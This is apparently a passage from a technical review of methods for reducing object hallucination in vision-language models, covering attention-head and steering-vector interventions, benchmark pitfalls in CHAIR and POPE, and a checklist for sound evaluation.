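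In *ASCD*, Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026) look for text-centred heads, which have a high ratio of text attention to image attention. Within a model, the same heads were text-centred for different photographs, longer captions and chest X-rays, but the heads differed between models. For each word, ASCD runs one pass that adjusts these heads to emphasize the image and another that weakens attention to the most-attended visual tokens. It then contrasts the two outputs, much as VCD does. CHAIR-S fell from 53.2% to 35.6% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 31.2% to 24.4% on Qwen2.5-VL, while POPE accuracy rose by about 1.2 points on each. Wang and colleagues don't report recall alongside these scores.

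In *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to study background tokens that draw a lot of attention. Most visual tokens start to decode to words related to the image in later layers, but some, called inert tokens, keep decoding to the same unrelated word, such as "kwiet", across layers. The models gave inert tokens a larger share of their image attention when generating hallucinated words than when generating correct ones.

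Their method, HAVAE, selects the heads that attend most to the other visual tokens and strengthens their attention to the image. On LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR-S fell from 48.2% to 18.2%, while the captions' F1 stayed about the same (76.4% before, 76.7% after). The effect was smaller on Qwen2-VL, where CHAIR-S fell from 27.6% to 22.8%. On Shikra, F1 dropped from 75.4% to 71.8%.

### System-prompt attention and the bias towards "yes"

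*System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses paired questions to study why models answer "yes" too often. The questions in each pair differ slightly in the image or the wording, and the correct answer is "yes" to one and "no" to the other. Paired accuracy counts a pair only if both answers are right. A model that always says "yes" gets half the questions right but has a paired accuracy of zero.

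In the last eight layers of LLaVA-1.5 7B, the researchers removed all attention to the tokens before the image and divided it between the image and the question in proportion to their existing shares. For example, if the system prompt has 0.7 of the attention, the image 0.1 and the question 0.2, the image ends up with 0.33 and the question with 0.67. The results, in percent, included:

| Benchmark | "Yes" answers, before | "Yes" answers, after | Paired accuracy, before | Paired accuracy, after |
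|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 89.8 | 59.6 | 9.8 | 19.1 |
| Winoground | 95.4 | 75.4 | 7.4 | 19.5 |
| NaturalBench | 85.7 | 66.7 | 21.6 | 34.6 |
| SugarCrepe | 92.0 | 85.7 | 15.2 | 25.9 |
| MME | 42.3 | 29.0 | 30.8 | 21.5 |

The model answered "yes" less often on every benchmark. This reduced performance on MME, where it had already answered "yes" too rarely. Its paired accuracy on HallusionBench and Winoground remained below the 25% expected from random guessing. On POPE, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.1% for adversarial questions but fell from 90.4% to 88.7% for random ones.

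Removing the attention without reassigning it had little effect. On all five benchmarks where the intervention helped, giving all the attention to the question worked better than giving it to the image, though only barely on BEAF, which uses photographs with objects edited out. Too little attention to the image therefore can't fully explain the bias.

The effect is also narrow. On NaturalBench questions with the options A and B, paired accuracy rose only from 39.5% to 41.5%. In one example, the model was asked whether a strawberry pizza was a normal scene. Its answer changed from "yes" to "no", though it described the topping as unusual both times. LLaVA-NeXT 7B responded much like LLaVA-1.5 7B, but proportional reassignment did not consistently improve LLaVA-1.5 13B and barely improved Qwen2-VL.

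### Choosing heads by observation or intervention

Attention weights can identify important heads. When Tang and colleagues switched off the four heads that attended most to the image, CHAIR-S rose from 20% to 46%, while switching off random heads left it at 20%. But switching off the heads most focused on the system prompt also made no difference. Switching off text-focused heads produced a clear improvement only in the early layers, where it lowered CHAIR-S to 15%.

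Attention to inert tokens is another signal that accompanies hallucination but isn't a useful target. When Chen and colleagues suppressed it, CHAIR-S rose from 18.2% to between 19.0% and 20.2%. Knowing where the inert tokens are still helped the researchers choose heads. When they ranked heads by attention to all visual tokens, including inert ones, CHAIR-S was only 7.8%, but F1 fell to 65.8%.

In *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) intervened on attention heads to find which ones drove false answers to questions with a false premise, such as "What colour is the knife?" for the kitchen photograph. They replaced each head's output with its output for a neutral question about the same image, then measured how much this reduced the false answer's advantage. Switching off the heads that drove the false answers reduced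 hallucination in all five models, while switching off random heads had little effect.

Switching off heads chosen on object questions also reduced hallucinations about attributes and relations. On InternVL3 8B, the hallucination rate fell from 69.0% to 42.9% for objects, from 84.9% to 59.1% for attributes and from 80.3% to 62.3% for relations. The effect transferred more broadly than Liu and colleagues found, but all three types of error involve following a false statement in the question.

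Their method, MACI, switches off these heads only when a classifier detects a conflict between image and question. On Qwen2.5-VL, MACI lowered the hallucination rate from 28.8% to 24.1%, while the rate with ASCD was 29.1%. Accuracy on questions without a false premise was 78.2% for the unmodified model, 77.7% with MACI and 63.5% with ASCD.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that ASCD's attention ratios do not separate hallucination heads from generally useful ones. But MACI was also designed for this kind of error, and its classifier was trained on labelled examples from the same benchmark. To compare the criteria fairly, researchers would need to select the same number of heads with each one and change them in the same way.

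### Comparison with steering directions

Liu and colleagues compared weakening their circuit with Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which trains a classifier on each head and steers along the direction that separates hallucinated from correct answers. Weakening the circuit reduced wrong "yes" answers by 7.4 points on average across the five models, compared with 4.1 for ITI. ITI did slightly better on InternVL3 8B, with 11.0 points against 10.0. Projecting out the average difference between hallucinated and correct states did not reduce wrong "yes" answers in any of the three models tested.

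One explanation is that a single direction misses part of the signal. The strongest direction within each component of the hallucination pathway accounted for an average of only 45% to 69% of the variation, depending on the model. Scaling a component's whole output affects every direction, but it also weakens any useful information the component carries. Changing heads isn't always more precise than steering. For example, HAVAE alters 450 of the 1,024 heads in LLaVA-1.5 7B.

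Patching takes much longer to set up than building a steering direction. Liu and colleagues needed 2 to 18 GPU hours per model, while GrAInS built a direction in about five minutes. The time added during text generation depends on the intervention. IRI raised LLaVA-1.5's time per word only from 36.0 to 36.5 milliseconds, whereas ASCD needs two passes for every word. Collecting attention weights takes little compute, so researchers could use them to shortlist heads and run patching experiments only on those, though this would miss important heads whose attention weights look ordinary.

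## Measuring whether an intervention reduced errors

Most results so far are lower CHAIR scores or higher POPE accuracy. Both can improve while the model uses the image no better than before.

Take the ten captions from the CHAIR example, which mention 50 objects, four of them absent. Suppose the photographs contain 92 objects, of which the captions name 46. Now delete the last sentence of every caption, and suppose those sentences mention 12 objects, three of them absent:

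| | Full captions | Last sentence deleted |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR-S | 30% | 10% |
| CHAIR-I | 8% | 2.6% |
| Object recall | 50% | 40% |

Both CHAIR scores fall by about two thirds, although the model is exactly the same. Deletion works so well here because invented objects tend to appear late in captions, as Zohrabi and colleagues found. But CHAIR-S would fall even if errors were equally likely everywhere. If each mentioned object has a probability *q* of being absent, independently of the others, a caption with *n* objects contains at least one error with probability

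$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

With *q* = 0.08, this is 34% for five objects and 28% for four. CHAIR-I would stay at 8%.

Steering can have the same effect as deletion if it makes captions shorter or makes the model name fewer objects in the same number of words.

### Hallucination and recall in six methods

Fazli and colleagues tested whether methods that reduce hallucination also reduce informativeness. They used the 7B versions of LLaVA-NeXT, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, with captions of up to 512 tokens. Two of their six methods, VCD and M3ID, use contrastive decoding. AGLA combines predictions from the full image and a masked copy, and CAAC adjusts the attention that visual tokens receive. CEI adds a vector that summarizes the context to the hidden states at layer 10, and AFTER edits 64 attention heads. On 500 COCO images, the results in percent were:

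| Method | LLaVA-NeXT, CHAIR-S | LLaVA-NeXT, recall | LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR-S | LLaVA-1.5, recall | InstructBLIP, CHAIR-S | InstructBLIP, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 33.0 | 64.7 | 46.6 | 79.6 | 50.8 | 75.7 |
| VCD | 42.6 | 69.9 | 53.8 | 80.0 | 59.2 | 74.8 |
| M3ID | 40.8 | 65.2 | 56.2 | 82.2 | 69.8 | 74.0 |
| CAAC | 30.0 | 64.8 | 38.2 | 74.4 | 38.6 | 72.8 |
| CEI | 30.6 | 64.5 | 31.0 | 68.6 | 30.4 | 69.2 |
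| AGLA | 29.6 | 59.4 | 55.2 | 78.2 | 51.0 | 72.4 |
| AFTER | 25.8 | 62.9 | 39.6 | 76.5 | 30.6 | 69.4 |

Versions of LLaVA-NeXT that hallucinated less also tended to mention less of the image. CHAIR-S correlated with recall at 0.73, and AMBER's Hal correlated with coverage at 0.70. The paper's tables imply CHAIR correlations of 0.90 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.79 for InstructBLIP. On AMBER, the correlation was 0.77 for LLaVA-1.5 but only 0.20 for InstructBLIP.

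Each correlation comes from seven points, one for the unmodified model and one for each of the six methods. Without VCD, the correlation of 0.73 falls to 0.47. VCD made LLaVA-NeXT name more real objects and more absent ones, so part of the correlation comes from a method that made hallucination worse. The correlation doesn't show that every successful method works by leaving objects out.

CAAC and CEI reduced CHAIR-S on LLaVA-NeXT with almost no change in recall, while their captions became 12% and 19% shorter. The reductions were small, 15 and 12 captions out of 500, and CEI slightly raised both CHAIR-I and AMBER's Hal. Both methods lost recall on the other two models, and CEI lost 11 points on LLaVA-1.5. Fazli and colleagues developed both methods. CEI used settings chosen for each of the three models, while the other methods mostly used their defaults.

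AFTER is a partial exception to the pattern. On LLaVA-NeXT, it had the lowest CHAIR-S and lost only 1.8 points of recall, and its captions were longer than the unmodified model's (216 tokens versus 173). On LLaVA-1.5, it slightly lowered AMBER's Hal and raised coverage from 48.7% to 51.4%. But AFTER used AMBER data to select its heads and train its editing module, so AMBER is not an independent test of it.

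The models are from 2023 and early 2024, each configuration ran with a single random seed, and the six methods don't include VaLSe or VTI.

### Stopping early and choosing rarer words

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, did examine VTI, along with Nullu. A model ends its answer by generating a special end-of-text token (EOS). They measured how far this token is from winning at step *t*:

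$$\text{margin}_t = \max_{y \neq \text{EOS}} z_t(y) - z_t(\text{EOS})$$

Here $z_t$ is the logit of each token. Suppose that after one sentence about the kitchen, the most likely next word has a logit of 12.0 and the end-of-text token has a logit of 11.2. The margin is 0.8, so the caption continues. If steering lowers the margin by 1, to −0.2, the caption ends there.

Using teacher forcing, Zhang and colleagues compared the margins with and without VTI on the same text. VTI lowered the margin throughout, which makes the model more likely to stop early. They then compared VTI and Nullu with their own method, MESA, on 1,000 COCO images:

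| Method | LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR-S | LLaVA-1.5, recall | LLaVA-1.5, length | Qwen-VL, CHAIR-S | Qwen-VL, recall | Qwen-VL, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 48.8 | 77.7 | 98.7 | 38.7 | 72.7 | 82.4 |
| VTI | 40.7 | 75.1 | 80.3 | 31.4 | 72.3 | 70.1 |
| Nullu | 44.8 | 75.1 | 97.8 | 34.2 | 71.8 | 81.0 |
| MESA | 31.0 | 75.8 | 93.5 | 29.0 | 72.7 | 83.7 |

VTI shortened LLaVA-1.5's captions by 19% and lowered recall by 2.6 points. Both reductions were larger than in VTI's own paper. Nullu lowered recall just as much in this test but kept captions near their normal length, so checking length alone would have missed the drop in recall.

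These results don't show how much of VTI's improvement comes from ending captions early. A direct test would be to cut each unsteered caption to the length of its steered counterpart and recompute CHAIR. If the shortened captions scored as well as the steered ones, caption length would account for all of VTI's improvement on CHAIR.

With Nullu, models used rare words more often, which flattened the distribution of word frequencies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this could increase the risk of hallucination. CHAIR might not detect such errors, because it checks only 80 types of object.

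A cap on caption length can hide early stopping. Chen and colleagues' main comparison of VaLSe with other methods limits captions to 64 tokens. If a method shortened captions from 99 tokens to 80, the cap would cut both to 64, so they would appear equally long. But when captions with and without the method both reach the limit, early stopping can't explain an improvement. Results with and without the cap are therefore more informative than either alone.

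### MESA's remedy

Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to how earlier methods build their steering directions. Masking an image or adding noise to it changes the model's visual input, but also when it stops generating text and which words it tends to produce. The difference between the hidden states for the original and altered images contains all of these changes.

MESA instead trains a small network to make a bounded change to the visual tokens. The change should make the model hallucinate while disturbing its other predictions as little as possible. With $P_{\text{ind}}$ for the word probabilities after the change, training minimizes

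$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k w_k\, \text{KL}\big(P_{\text{ind}} \,\|\, P_{\text{hall}}^{(k)}\big) + \text{KL}\big(P_{\text{ind}} \,\|\, P_{\text{orig}}\big)$$

The first part pulls the predictions towards $P_{\text{hall}}^{(k)}$, the model's predictions when it receives a noisy, masked, blurred or shuffled image, or no image. The weights $w_k$ are larger for inputs that change the predictions more. The second part pulls them towards the original predictions $P_{\text{orig}}$ but leaves out roughly the five most likely words, so these can change freely. MESA then takes the first principal component of the differences between the original and altered hidden states and adds it at every layer as the model generates text.

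On LLaVA-1.5, MESA reduced CHAIR-S by 17.8 points, while captions became 5% shorter and recall fell by 1.9 points. On AMBER, Hal fell from 36.4% to 27.4%, while coverage fell only from 50.9% to 50.4%. VTI reached nearly the same Hal (28.1%), but its coverage was 47.6%. MESA therefore preserves informativeness better than VTI, though both models tested date from 2023.

The ablation makes the explanation less convincing. Using only the part of the loss that encourages hallucination lowered CHAIR-S slightly, from 48.8% to 46.4%, while using only the part that preserves the original predictions lowered it to 41.6%. The better direction of the two therefore came from a change that wasn't trained to cause hallucination, although combining both parts worked best. The training targets also cover only the first word of each answer. If the prompts ask for captions, that word is usually something like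 "The", which carries little information about objects.

### Shifts between "yes" and "no"

VCD's gains on POPE come partly from the model answering "yes" more often, and Yin and colleagues got similar gains by adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt.

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examined the individual answers. LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 3,710 of 9,000 POPE questions about COCO images, and 257 of those answers were wrong. A method that targets hallucination should lower the score of "yes" for these 257 and leave it unchanged for the other 3,453. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 3.32 for the wrong answers and 3.60 for the right ones, and the log-odds rose for 96.5% of the wrong answers.

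The researchers then added the same constant to the log-odds of "yes" for every question, so the adjustment did not depend on the image. The best constant raised accuracy from 85.5% to 86.9%, more than VCD or the two other contrastive methods they tested did. They chose the constant using the same questions they tested it on, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

Bendre and colleagues' conclusion that such methods carry no signal about hallucination is too strong for one of them, Self-Introspective Decoding (SID). SID compares the model's normal predictions with its predictions from the least informative visual tokens. It raised the log-odds of "yes" by 3.11 when that answer was right but only 1.61 when it was wrong, and the size of the shift separated the two cases with an AUROC of 69%. Bendre and colleagues dismiss this difference because hallucination explains under 3% of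 the variation in the shift. But only 7% of the "yes" answers were hallucinations, and a category that rare can't explain much variation unless the difference is very large.

Researchers can compare methods at the same recall to tell whether steering improved the model's use of the image or only made it answer "yes" less often. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of present objects and wrongly says "yes" to 20% of absent ones, and steering changes these figures to 85% and 10%. Researchers could subtract a constant from the unmodified model's score for "yes" until its recall is also 85%. If its wrong "yes" answers fall to 12%, then only two points of the ten-point reduction can be credited to better use of the image.

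MESA's results need this comparison too. On POPE's popular COCO questions, its reported precision and recall imply that wrong "yes" answers about absent objects fell from 24% to 10%, while the share of present objects recognized fell from 90% to 85%. The total share of "yes" answers fell from 57% to 48%. This is a good tradeoff, but part of it may be achievable without steering.

Another approach is to change the image and check whether the answer changes to match. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covered one object in each of 500 COCO training images with a black patch. LLaVA-1.5 7B recognized 95.4% of the objects before masking but correctly answered "no" for only 49.0% afterwards. Larger Qwen2-VL models did worse, correctly answering "no" 94.2% of the time at 2B parameters, 77.8% at 7B and 64.2% at 72B. An intervention that only made a model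 answer "no" more often would improve answers about the masked images but worsen those about the originals. The test isn't perfect, because a model may infer a hidden monitor from a black patch on a desk in front of a keyboard.

### Wrong labels in POPE

POPE takes its official answers from COCO's labels, and label errors make more of the "yes" answers wrong than the "no" answers. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people check all 500 images. They found that 9.3% of the official "yes" answers were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" answers. In one image, COCO's annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle.

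Roughly 140 of POPE's original "yes" labels are wrong, so a model that answered every question correctly would have a recall of at most 90.7% on those labels. InternVL2.5 26B had 93.5%, so it agreed with at least 42 of the wrong labels. It ranked first of 17 models by average F1 on POPE but tenth on the corrected labels, while InternVL2.5 78B rose from twelfth to second. The 78B model answers "yes" less often, and POPE's original labels counted some of its correct answers as errors.

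The same bias affects comparisons before and after steering. If a method makes a model say "yes" more often, it gets credit for some objects that aren't there. On POPE's random questions, the number of wrong "yes" answers nearly doubled for most models after the labels were corrected, so a change of a few answers there means little. CHAIR has a related problem with visible objects that lack labels.

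Even with corrected labels, many models get more than 90% of both kinds of question right, which leaves little room to compare them. RePOPE also has more "no" than "yes" questions, so a model that always said "no" would score about 57%.

### Greedy decoding and random noise as controls

A model that always picks the likeliest word (greedy decoding) tends to hallucinate less than one that samples words at random. Bendre and colleagues measured the difference in CHAIR-S on 500 COCO images:

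| Method | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with only VCD's cutoff for unlikely words | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

A paper that compared a greedy steered model with a sampled baseline could report an eight-point gain on Qwen2.5-VL even if the steering vector did nothing. AGLA may have had the opposite problem, because it samples words by default on some models, while Fazli and colleagues' baseline was greedy. Sampling alone could account for much of the rise in CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5, from 46.6% for the baseline to 55.2% for AGLA.

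Recall on POPE can help show whether a baseline sampled its answers. POPE's three settings use the same questions about present objects, so a model with greedy decoding should have the same recall in each. In the MESA paper, the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 had recalls of 90.9%, 90.1% and 89.5%, while MESA had 85.2% in all three. The baseline may therefore have sampled its answers, although the paper reports greedy decoding.

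Bendre and colleagues also replaced VCD's adjustments with random numbers that had a similar average and spread. CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5 was 51.4% with the random numbers and 57.2% with VCD. The equivalent control for steering is a random vector of the same length, added at the same layers and strength. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, Huang (2026) recommends this control because any large enough change can disrupt a model's behaviour. Several random vectors are better than one, because a single vector might help by chance.

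Newer models still make these errors. With greedy decoding, about 23% of Qwen2.5-VL's captions and 29% of InternVL3's mentioned at least one object that wasn't in the image, compared with half of LLaVA-1.5's. The two newer models are fairly small open models from 2025, so these rates may not apply to the largest current systems. Steering needs access to hidden states, which the developers of closed models don't normally provide.

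Among steering methods tested on Qwen2.5-VL, TLVS and Revis lowered CHAIR-S, but VTI raised it. The unmodified model's CHAIR-S ranges from 22.8% to 35.2% across the studies discussed here. This spread is larger than many of the reported improvements, so a method's score is meaningful only when compared with a baseline from the same experiment.

### Costs to general ability

A steering vector can reduce hallucination and still make the model worse at other tasks. Fazli and colleagues tested this with MMStar, which has 1,500 multiple-choice questions that require the image. Overall accuracy, in percent, was:

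| Method | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.0 |
| VCD | 35.2 | 32.7 | 28.5 |
| M3ID | 33.5 | 33.3 | 30.8 |
| CAAC | 33.5 | 32.5 | 29.9 |
| CEI | 33.7 | 31.4 | 28.3 |
| AGLA | 32.9 | 31.3 | 33.8 |
| AFTER | 33.1 | 32.4 | 33.1 |

No method improved more than one of the three models. Most differences are small enough to be chance, since an accuracy of about a third on 1,500 questions has a standard error of 1.2 points. The declines of more than three points on InstructBLIP with VCD and CEI are less likely to be chance. Accuracy on questions about fine details fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and method, which is the most consistent sign of damage. In other categories, accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. On LLaVA-1.5, for example, AGLA raised accuracy by 6.4 points in mathematics and lowered it by 10.4 in science and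 technology.

MMStar is also a weak test of whether steering harms these models, because they barely do better than guessing and so have little ability to lose. With four options, random answers would be right 25% of the time, but the unmodified LLaVA-NeXT scored only 17.6% in science and technology.

Nguyen and colleagues found larger losses with Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which adds the average difference between hidden states for good and bad answers. On Qwen2.5-VL 7B, CAA reduced accuracy by 17.1 points on MMMU, a broad test of questions with images, while their own method, GrAInS, reduced it by 0.5. On Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model, CAA lost 17.8 points on a broad knowledge test and GrAInS lost 0.1. The loss depends on the steering strength, so a fair comparison would set both methods to reduce hallucination equally and then measure how much accuracy each one loses.

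### Answers fixed and answers broken

An intervention can improve results on average while making many answers worse. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested CAA on the text-only model Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For many behaviours, steering worked on average but had no effect, or the opposite effect, on some inputs.

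Steering was more reliable when the differences between good and bad examples pointed in similar directions. For example, the differences (3, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 2) have the mean (2, 1), and their cosine similarities to it are 0.89, 1.00 and 0.80. The differences (3, 0), (4, 0) and (−1, 3) have the same mean, but with similarities of 0.89, 0.89 and 0.14. Both sets give the same steering vector, but it poorly represents the third difference in the second set. Steering also worked better when the good and bad examples were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

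Researchers could run both checks on a vision-language model before generating any text, because they already have the hidden states from building the vector. Braun's tests used neither images nor captions, so they don't show whether the checks would predict fewer hallucinations.

Huang defines two rates for counting the effects on individual answers. The repair rate is the share of wrong answers that the intervention corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and two methods both raise this to 840:

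| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected | 50 of 200 | 130 of 200 |
| Right answers spoiled | 10 of 800 | 90 of 800 |
| Repair rate | 25% | 65% |
| Harm rate | 1.3% | 11.3% |
| Change in accuracy | +4 points | +4 points |

Method B might suit a system that can detect doubtful answers and steer only those. It would make about one in nine correct answers wrong if it were applied to every answer.

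These counts also show how certain the improvement is. The standard error of the change is roughly the square root of the number of answers that switched between right and wrong, divided by the number of questions. That gives 0.8 points for method A and 1.5 for method B. The standard error of CAAC's three-point gain on LLaVA-NeXT (15 captions out of 500) likewise depends on how many captions switched. It would be 0.8 points if CAAC fixed 15 captions and spoiled none, but 2.0 points if it fixed 60 and spoiled 45.

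For captions, researchers can apply the same approach to each object by counting the invented objects that the intervention removes, the real objects it also removes and any invented objects it adds.

### A checklist for steering experiments

The following checks cover the problems above, and several of them also appear in Huang's review:

- Report the average caption length before and after steering, with and without a short cap. If steering shortens the captions, cut the unmodified ones to the same length and score them again.
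- Report recall or coverage next to every hallucination score. For yes/no questions, report the share of "yes" answers and compare methods at equal recall.
- Steer with several random directions of the same length, at the same layers and strength. If the method uses attribution maps, repeat it with random maps as well.
- Use the same decoding, prompt and token limit for the baseline and the steered model, and include greedy decoding.
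- Repeat the experiment with different samples of images and different random seeds, and report the spread.
- Choose the direction, layers and strength on images and questions that don't appear in the test, and use corrected labels where they exist.
- Measure general ability at the strength that produced the reduction in hallucination, on tasks the unmodified model can do.
- Count the answers that steering spoils as well as those it corrects.
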